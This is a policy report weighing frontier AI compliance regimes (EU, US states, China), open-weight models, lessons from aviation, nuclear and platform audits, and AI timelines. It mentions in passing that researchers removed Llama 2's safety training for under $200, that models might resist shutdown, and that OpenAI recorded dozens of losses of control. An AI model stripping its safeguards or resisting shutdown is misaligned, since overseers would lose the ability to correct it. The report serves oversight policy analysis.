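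For frontier AI, duties to test, secure and document the model itself are therefore the most likely to spread beyond Europe. A developer that tightens security around its weights to comply with EU rules also protects people elsewhere. Duties on labels, complaints or particular features will probably stay in Europe, however much time passes.

### State laws as an American standard

California, New York and Illinois may have more influence over frontier developers than the EU does. They have about 20% of the US population, but legislators estimate that they make up about 40% of the country's AI market, according to WTOP News. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that their laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. In practice, that includes nearly every major developer in the world.

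OpenAI has started to treat the three laws as one standard. It endorsed the Illinois bill and published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit all three states. This makes sense because people in Utah can also read a safety framework published for Californians, and OpenAI would gain little by making different promises in each state.

OpenAI published a safety framework before any of these laws existed, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the laws changed how it develops models. A company may endorse a law because it expects compliance to cost little. A better test will come if California adopts rules that developers oppose, such as the cap on recursive self-improvement. A developer could respond by moving that research to another state. California could still regulate the sale of the resulting model to Californians, but courts might not let it control research done elsewhere.

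### How far behind China is

Campos and Dawn Ace's main reservation about later timelines was that China would be more likely to lead. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap at the frontier may be wider than the gap between public models.

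The difference in computing capacity is larger. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, and Chinese developers also use many smaller data centres and have rented chips abroad. But the gap suggests that China would struggle to match the largest American training runs today.

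More years could change that. China has plenty of electricity, and its main shortage is of advanced chips, which Huawei makes in much smaller numbers than Nvidia. Export controls slow China down but also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, and over ten or fifteen years the second effect may become larger. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues, but American policy has already changed direction several times. If advanced AI arrives by 2029, the leading developers will very probably be American, but it is much harder to predict who will lead if it arrives in 2040.

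A country that trails in AI can still limit what other countries' rules achieve. Suppose American law stops every American developer from releasing a model that can help design a dangerous virus. If a Chinese developer is seven months behind and faces no such rule, the law delays public access to that ability by about seven months. That could be enough time to prepare some defences, but it's a much smaller benefit than preventing access.

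### China's own rules

If Chinese developers took the lead in AI, they would still be regulated. China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022, and its rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, four months after officials published the first draft. The EU took ten times as long to go from requesting AI standards to having the first one with legal effect. Chinese officials could move faster partly because they did not need agreement from independent legislators or national standards bodies.

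Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, is unusually specific. It lists 31 risks and calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

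Companies in China had registered 302 generative AI services with the internet regulator by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. There is less evidence of how well companies comply after registering. In June 2025 the regulator said that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products that broke the rules. The campaign shows that the regulator was willing to act, but also that many products had reached the public without complying. Outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate, because the regulator did not publish how many products it checked, and companies' security assessments are not public.

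These rules mainly address political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial harm. At the end of 2025, they did not apply to models that a company developed and used without offering them to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore pass every required test without finding out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist shutdown. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons, but compliance is voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

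China's rules have good reach over AI services offered to the public within its borders, but they are a poor fit for the most severe risks. Poor fit may be easier to correct than poor reach, because officials already have a register, a testing procedure and the power to keep a product off the market. They could add tests for dangerous abilities within months if they wanted to. In the long run, whether China decides to use its own system against severe risks may matter more than whether Western rules spread there.

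### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The best ones are now Chinese. Regulators have one good opportunity to influence such a model before its release, because existing copies will still work afterwards even if the developer complies with every order or goes bankrupt.

A ban does little once a model's weights are public, as Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the weights from Hugging Face and run the model themselves. The emergency powers under discussion in the United States have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's own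 work on a model or the developer's use of it, but this would not affect copies on other people's computers.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is sensible for a small company adapting a model to its business, but someone who makes a model dangerous may also fall below it and have no duties under the EU AI Act's rules for model developers.

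One advantage of open weights for a compliance regime is that researchers can examine the model in depth without the developer's permission, which few auditors of closed models can do. These researchers may find a dangerous ability sooner, but they can't recall the model if they do.

Longer timelines make this problem worse because downloaded models accumulate. By 2035 people would have another nine years of releases to choose from, and cheaper computers to run them on. Regulators could reduce the danger by requiring tests before release, but a single capable developer not covered by the rule would be enough to defeat it. Defences that don't depend on the developer, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would then matter more than auditing.

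More time seems likely to help rules survive once they take effect, and to let states prepare laws they can pass after an incident. It may also let China extend its rules to severe risks. It will probably do little to strengthen the Brussels effect. It also makes a Chinese lead and a large stock of capable open models more likely.

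## Whether compliance regimes improved over decades in other industries

Commercial flying and American nuclear power both became much safer over several decades of regulation, though better technology explains part of the gain. Long-running regimes have also failed badly. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification under one of the world's oldest safety regimes, and a French company sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone under a valid European certificate. The EU's yearly audits of large online platforms, the closest digital comparison, have become more favourable since 2024 but not much more informative.

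### Commercial aviation

The United States began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots under a 1926 law. In 1944, governments agreed in Chicago that the country where an international flight crashes must investigate. Under detailed rules adopted in 1951, investigators look for causes in order to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts.

Accident statistics for jets start in 1959. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing's data, puts the rate at more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures that year and less than five by 1969. Jets made few flights in 1959, so the first figure is rough. MIT News' *Study* gives the results of Arnold Barnett of MIT's calculations of a passenger's risk of dying on each boarding since 1968, including deaths from deliberate attacks.

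| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell 39-fold, and the improvement shows no clear sign of slowing. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which has more recent figures, compares the last two decades and finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%.

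Boeing and Airbus both exclude the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, from their 2025 counts because investigators have not yet classified its cause. Including it would raise Airbus's fatal accident rate for the year from 0.09 to about 0.11 per million flights.

Better aircraft are the main rival explanation for the fall in accidents. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides jets into four generations. Fourth-generation jets, whose software stops pilots from exceeding safe limits, averaged 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over the latest ten years, and third-generation jets averaged 0.14. The last ten-year average for the second generation, which dates from the 1960s, was 1.11. At that rate, the 35.2 million flights of 2025 would have produced about 39 fatal accidents instead of three or four.

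That comparison overstates the effect of technology. The older jets flew mostly in decades when training and air traffic control were also worse, and Airbus has an interest in selling new aircraft. Regulators also made airlines install some of the technology. After an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. A mid-air collision over California in 1986 led Congress to require collision-avoidance systems. In both cases, investigators identified a cause and the government then made every airline address it.

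Differences in air safety between countries are also hard to explain by technology alone. In 2018–2022, passengers in the worst-performing group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so much of the gap must come from how people maintain, fly and supervise the aircraft. But poorer countries also have older fleets and worse airports, so weak regulation can't account for the whole gap.

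### American nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors realised that one bad operator could ruin them all, and later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

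INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant against objectives that are often stricter than the law. The teams include staff borrowed from other plants, more than 600 of them in 2006. Each plant gets a numerical rating, which INPO keeps from the public but shares with the industry's mutual insurer. If managers ignore a serious problem, INPO can take it to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to get. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

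Safety at U.S. nuclear plants has improved substantially since the 1980s by several measures. The median number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per plant fell from 7.3 in 1980 to zero by 1998, according to NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). INPO reports that workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. Using the NRC's risk models, NEI estimates that risk fell by a factor of three to seven at a range of representative plants.

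INPO was describing its own work, and NEI is the industry's trade association. The averages could also have improved because bad plants closed. NEI found that closures have made little difference since 2000, but it did not check the 1980s and 1990s, when much of the improvement happened.

A low shutdown count can also be misleading, because operators can lower it by hesitating to shut down a reactor when they should. According to an NRC staff paper, INPO's president warned in September 1989 that pressure from regulators and the public on particular indicators, including unplanned shutdowns, could lead operators into unsafe practices.

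Economists have looked for other causes. When states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after these sales. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so the new owners had a strong reason to prevent faults. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found a much smaller effect. The sales also came too late to explain the gains of the 1980s.

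Slow, careful licensing may have made nuclear reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. The extra scrutiny may not be the cause, but the correlation held after many statistical controls.

None of these figures directly measures the risk people fear most, which is a meltdown. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. If the true risk were one per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 16 years on average with today's 95 or so reactors, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none over that period. The record is therefore consistent with the industry being very safe, but isn't proof of it.

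In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was then 22 years old, and the industry's indicators were excellent. INPO calls the event a defining moment and traced it partly to the plant's safety culture. Every American plant then had to act on INPO's recommendations.

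### The 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do the checking on its behalf. Boeing chose and managed these employees under a system it adopted in 2009. In a 2016 survey, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down without the pilots' command, based on a reading from a single sensor. Late in development, the company made the software about four times as powerful, but the FAA's engineers did not get an updated assessment of the danger. On 29 October 2018, a sensor failed on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died.

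The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after this second crash, and it stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. In terms of the four-factor formula, detection failed before the first crash and response failed after it.

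The Boeing 737 MAX is a case where newer technology was more dangerous at first. In Boeing's figures, the MAX still has 0.27 fatal hull losses (aircraft destroyed, with deaths) per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous version of the 737.

This part of the regime had weakened over time. As the FAA gained confidence in Boeing, it delegated more, and Congress encouraged it to go further in a law signed about three weeks before the Lion Air crash. Congress reversed course in a 2020 law that gave the FAA a say in who does the delegated work. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and accident investigators criticised both Boeing's oversight of its factory and the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

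All this happened while flying overall kept getting safer. A mature regime can improve on average and still miss a serious danger at one large manufacturer. That is a bigger problem in AI, which has only a handful of leading developers.

### PIP implants and the shortage of certifiers

Since the 1990s, manufacturers of medical devices in the EU have hired private certifiers, called notified bodies, to check their more dangerous products. The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV visited eight times, always by appointment, but never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit.

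French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then around 300,000 women had the implants. American inspectors had visited PIP in 2000 and sent a warning letter about serious manufacturing failings. They were inspecting saline implants, a different product, but their findings suggest that a more demanding inspection could have exposed problems much earlier.

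TÜV said that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, unless something suggested that a device might not comply. So a certifier could have followed the rules for a decade without checking what was in the implants.

The EU adopted a stricter medical device law in 2017. It required surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and made every certifier requalify. The law began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By then only about 20 certifiers had qualified, compared with more than 80 under the old rules. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals feared losing devices they relied on, so in 2023 the EU gave existing products until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply,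 depending on their risk.

The last of those deadlines falls more than 18 years after French inspectors uncovered the fraud. In December 2025, with the transition unfinished, the European Commission proposed simplifying the law. There is still no good evidence on whether the reform has made patients safer, partly because companies did not have to start using the EU's central device database until May 2026.

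The shortage is a good reason to train AI auditors before the law requires audits. Illinois has allowed some time for this, but if there are too few competent auditors in 2028, legislators will face the same choice between delaying the audits and accepting weak ones.

### Three rounds of platform audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law that makes online services responsible for handling illegal content and reducing wider risks, such as harm to children or elections. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. These audits are a better guide to AI than reactor inspections are, because online services, like AI systems, change constantly and depend on secret algorithms.

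The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act came out in late 2024 and the second round a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG also carries out some of the audits.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in the comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Services with no overall opinion | 11% | 9% |
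| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes the trend as steady improvement, but the percentages for single duties leave out cases where the auditor declined to reach a conclusion. Suppose auditors judge 100 duties and find 11 violations. If they decline to judge five of those 11 the following year, and nothing else changes, the share of negative opinions falls from 11% to 6%. This example doesn't show how much of the real decline came from auditors declining to judge. The group of services also changed in 2025, when four new ones joined.

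Auditors often decline to judge compliance because the large accounting firms jointly adopted a policy on when to do so. Their guidance says that if the Commission is investigating a platform over a duty, the auditor should often give no opinion on that duty, since the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. This leaves gaps in the audits where a violation is already suspected. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no legal basis for the policy.

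In the first round, the social network X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the policy and concluded that X had broken some of its duties to assess and reduce risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties. For the second round, X hired BDO, which followed the policy and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). An auditor who fears being replaced for an honest report, as in the earlier numerical example, can now cite X's change of auditor.

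Auditors and critics also disagree about which standards auditors should apply. The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. Holznagel expected the auditors to interpret them, but in its audit of Facebook, EY copied out the law and added Facebook's own definitions. Facebook counts 72 hours as timely when handling complaints, and treats users as frequent offenders only after seven violations in a year. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The auditors in Illinois will have a similar problem with developers' own frameworks.

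The auditors did little testing of the algorithms either. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance about how the platforms' algorithms were designed or worked. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods with little technical depth. It proposes creating simulated users and recording what the platform shows them. In earlier research that it cites, TikTok told some test accounts that it had recommended videos because "You commented on similar videos", although the accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's documents could have missed this false explanation.

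The third round is now coming out, and some of it is better. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most platforms now compare their practices with the guidelines. This gives auditors a firmer standard to check against than the company's own definitions. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on child protection for the second year running and rejected the company's reasons for not verifying ages across the site.

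But many auditors again declined to judge compliance with duties under investigation. KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's protection of minors, and Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the retailer Shein. Several companies have changed how they score risks, which makes it harder to compare years. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the audits now cover more, including a code of conduct on disinformation. A change in the share of negative opinions in 2026 will therefore be even harder to interpret.

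So far, clearer rules and a more independent-minded auditor seem to have made more difference than an extra year of practice. Three rounds are too few to judge the regime's long-term prospects, and the Commission plans to finish its evaluation of the law by November 2027. The Commission designated ChatGPT, a frontier product, as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the stricter duties will apply to it from the end of December, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*.

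### What aviation and nuclear power had that AI may lack

Aviation and nuclear power both had plenty of small failures to study. Boeing lists 36 jet accidents in 2025, most of which injured nobody. They include scraped tails, a collision with swans and several bumps between parked aircraft. INPO collects data on everything from single components to whole plants, according to ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). AI developers now have plenty of small failures too, judging by OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control. But each developer mostly counts its own, and California's reporting law did not even cover the attack on Hugging Face. Governments could change this quickly by widening reporting duties.

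Someone independent also has to find out what went wrong and tell everyone who could make the same mistake. American air accident investigators work for a separate agency from the FAA, so they can criticise it, and they publish their findings. INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential but sends the lessons to every operator, so publishing everything may not be essential. AI has no such permanent investigator, and the outside researchers who studied OpenAI's incident had only a limited brief.

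Slow product cycles may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. Third-generation jets, which first entered service in 1980, still made 41% of flights in 2025, so an investigation can take two years and still produce lessons for thousands of aircraft. Even in aviation, the airline association IATA is worried about widespread delays in finishing investigations, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. An AI model may be out of use before a two-year investigation ends. Investigators should therefore concentrate on how developers contain their models and decide on releases, because these practices change more slowly than the models.

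When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines had fewer than 400 of them, all in known locations. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. In the United States, a similar power over frontier AI has only been proposed, and it would not work on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

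The nuclear companies also had a strong reason to police one another. An accident at any plant could have closed the rest, and they shared some of the cost through their mutual insurer. In 1979 they also had little reason to hide good ideas from each other, because most were local monopolies. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one company's failure may bring its rivals business. Still, public anger about AI agents has extended to several companies. The non-profit groups that sued in November 2026 named five developers, and a much worse incident could bring restrictions on all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding pressure by having governments buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have a financial stake in the quality of the audits.

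AI could meet most of these conditions within a few years if governments and developers chose to act, though regulators have little control over the speed of its product cycles. Even meeting the conditions would not guarantee effective oversight. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had independent investigators and the power to ground the plane, but it did not ground it until after the second crash.

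### Why these records may be poor guides

The safety regimes in aviation and nuclear power are famous partly because they succeeded. A fair sample would also include regimes that governments abolished after they failed, because leaving them out makes older regimes look better than they are. For example, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling was 28 years old when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The government dissolved the agency soon afterwards.

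It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement compliance regimes caused. No experiment compared countries flying modern jets with and without certification, or American reactors inside and outside INPO. The randomised studies of workplace inspections and of Gujarat's auditors are much better evidence that checking can reduce harm, but they cover only a few years, so they can't show what decades of practice add. Checks can also become less accurate with age, as Europe's old car emissions test did.

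The most serious objection is that aviation became safe by learning from disasters. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, with 30,434 deaths on board. The industry survived each accident and could change its aircraft before the next one. If an advanced AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, developers and regulators would have to get the important safeguards right before the first such accident.

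Nuclear power is the better model for that situation, because its operators had to learn mainly from faults that stopped short of disaster. They could do so because physicists and engineers understood fairly well how a stuck valve or a failed pump might lead to a meltdown. Researchers cannot predict as reliably which small AI failures could grow into large ones. More years of research might make that possible, and regulators would then know which of the many incidents to worry about.

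## What uncertain AI timelines imply for investing in compliance now

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than a decade on when AI will transform the economy. Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, before the first frontier audits are due in Illinois. A slow compliance project can still be a good investment unless transformative AI is quite likely to arrive early. Each year of delay makes the project a worse investment.

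### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI starts to improve itself very rapidly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

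The group has changed its dates several times this year. In February 2026 it judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario and pushed its forecast for artificial general intelligence back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Two months later its dates were moving closer again, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers going from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Anyone who had based a five-year plan on the group's latest date would have had to rewrite it at least twice.

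Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about catastrophic risks, expects a longer wait. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the automation of all remote work is 2045. User forecasts on the site Metaculus fell in between in early 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*.

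| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that transforms the world | 50% by 2038 |
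| Erdil, cited by Ord | Automation of all remote work | 50% by 2045 |

These forecasts are about different events, which explains some of the spread. AI could run an AI company's research years before it does most people's jobs. The forecasts were also made at different times, and only the first two reflect this autumn's evidence.

Recent forecasting errors are a reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

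If AI takes over AI research in 2027, New York's frontier law will be in force, but the first audit reports in Illinois will still be at least a year away. Europe could not have a harmonised standard for general-purpose models before about 2029, even at its faster pace. If Ord's median is right, Illinois will have had about ten rounds of audits by the time they matter most.

### How much AI research AI already does

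The November forecast relied heavily on evidence from one company. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It either led or collaborated closely with staff on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it is publishing such figures because the public needs more information as the world considers slowing down.

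The share of research work that AI does differs from how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's development work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought most of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was less than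 4% even in their most aggressive model.

The estimate has weaknesses. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic also redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster (his full response is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

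METR studied only Anthropic, but Google's leaders have also said that AI is helping to build their models. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI was already improving the company's training and release speed, and he expected further acceleration over the next year. Neither remark includes a figure to compare with METR's.

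OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

AI is probably speeding up research at some leading companies, but outsiders can't say with much confidence by how much. A reasonable planner should take a 2027 timeline seriously without planning only for it.

### A fast measure against a slow regime

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. The fast one, perhaps placing outside evaluators inside a developer, brings 4 units of benefit whenever advanced AI arrives. The slow one, a full audit regime, brings 10 units if AI arrives after the regime is ready and 1 unit if AI arrives first. If q is the chance that AI arrives first, the slow regime's expected benefit is:

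10 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 10 − 9q

This is more than 4 when q is below two-thirds. Below that threshold, the foundation should choose the slow regime even if it thinks the regime will probably be too late.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. On that view, a regime that takes five years has an expected benefit of 8.2 units, twice that of the fast measure. The slow regime would also be better on Lifland and colleagues' figures for white-collar work if it were ready by the end of 2027, though its expected benefit would be only 4.15 units at the top of their range. But almost no slow regime could be ready by then. For one that needed until 2030, the chance on their figures that AI arrives first would presumably be above two-thirds, and the fast measure would be better.

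Starting later makes the slow regime less attractive. Assume the regime takes four years to build and that AI, if it hasn't yet arrived, has a 15% chance of arriving each year.

| Start | Ready in | Chance that AI arrives first | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 years | 48% | 5.7 |
| In 1 year | 5 years | 56% | 5.0 |
| In 2 years | 6 years | 62% | 4.4 |
| In 3 years | 7 years | 68% | 3.9 |

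A three-year delay makes the better project the worse one. But if AI hasn't arrived by then, the regime will still take four years, the chance of early arrival will still be 48%, and starting will look just as worthwhile as it does today. A government can therefore postpone the work every year without seeming to have missed its chance.

The table also shows that a short delay can be worthwhile. If a team can finish the fast measure in a year, doing it first reduces the expected benefit from the slow regime by 0.7 units but gains close to 4, provided the two benefits can be added together. Waiting three years for better forecasts brings no such offsetting gain.

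A half-finished regime may be worth more than 1 unit. If it is worth 3, the slow regime is better until the chance of early arrival reaches 86%; if it is worth nothing, the threshold is 60%. The post *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* complains that people ignore these partial benefits when they drop projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones. According to the post, the faster projects are often worse and may achieve less even over the same period.

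Parts of a compliance regime differ in how useful they are before they are finished. An auditor halfway through training can already help check a developer's access logs. A half-written European standard has no legal effect, although companies may follow the draft voluntarily. Training auditors is therefore a safer investment than drafting standards if AI might arrive soon.

The benefit of 10 units for late arrival may also be too high. By then a legislature may have repealed the regime, or the leading developers may be in China. If these risks reduce the benefit to 7 units, the break-even chance of early arrival falls from two-thirds to one half.

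### Whether strategy should depend on timelines

Miles Brundage, who later led the 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, once argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022) that most of the right actions were the same across any reasonable range of timelines. These included better risk assessment, coordination between developers, and getting serious regulation started. He accepted that a one-year timeline would call for different plans than a hundred-year one, but thought few people were choosing between the two.

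Campos and Dawn Ace wrote their post partly in reply. They thought a difference of more than a couple of years in timelines should change the plan, and they gave a 75% chance that working on governance inside companies is more promising if advanced AI arrives before 2030. They reasoned that on short timelines only a few companies would be competing to build it, and some of those had governance staff who took the risks seriously. Later, more companies would be competing, and governments would be building AI too. They also gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030.

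Companies can introduce measures quickly because no legislature has to vote on them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic repeated its plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees. But a company can withdraw such access just as quickly, and several developers have already weakened their promises to pause. A law requiring the access would take longer to arrive but would be harder to undo.

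When Brundage left OpenAI, he still thought many policies did not depend much on the exact date, but he had come to think forecasting was useful because most policymakers act only when a problem seems urgent (Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*). Soon afterwards, in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, he told people to help within months instead of planning to have an impact several years later, and said the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. The country still has none. If everyone had taken his advice literally, nobody would have started the slow work that could be producing results by 2028.

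In *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark looked for "no regret" actions, which are useful on any timeline. He listed outside testing and evaluation, better security at frontier developers, and government monitoring of AI's economic effects. Each would help whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040. But he wrote that they would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if it came in late 2026 or 2027.

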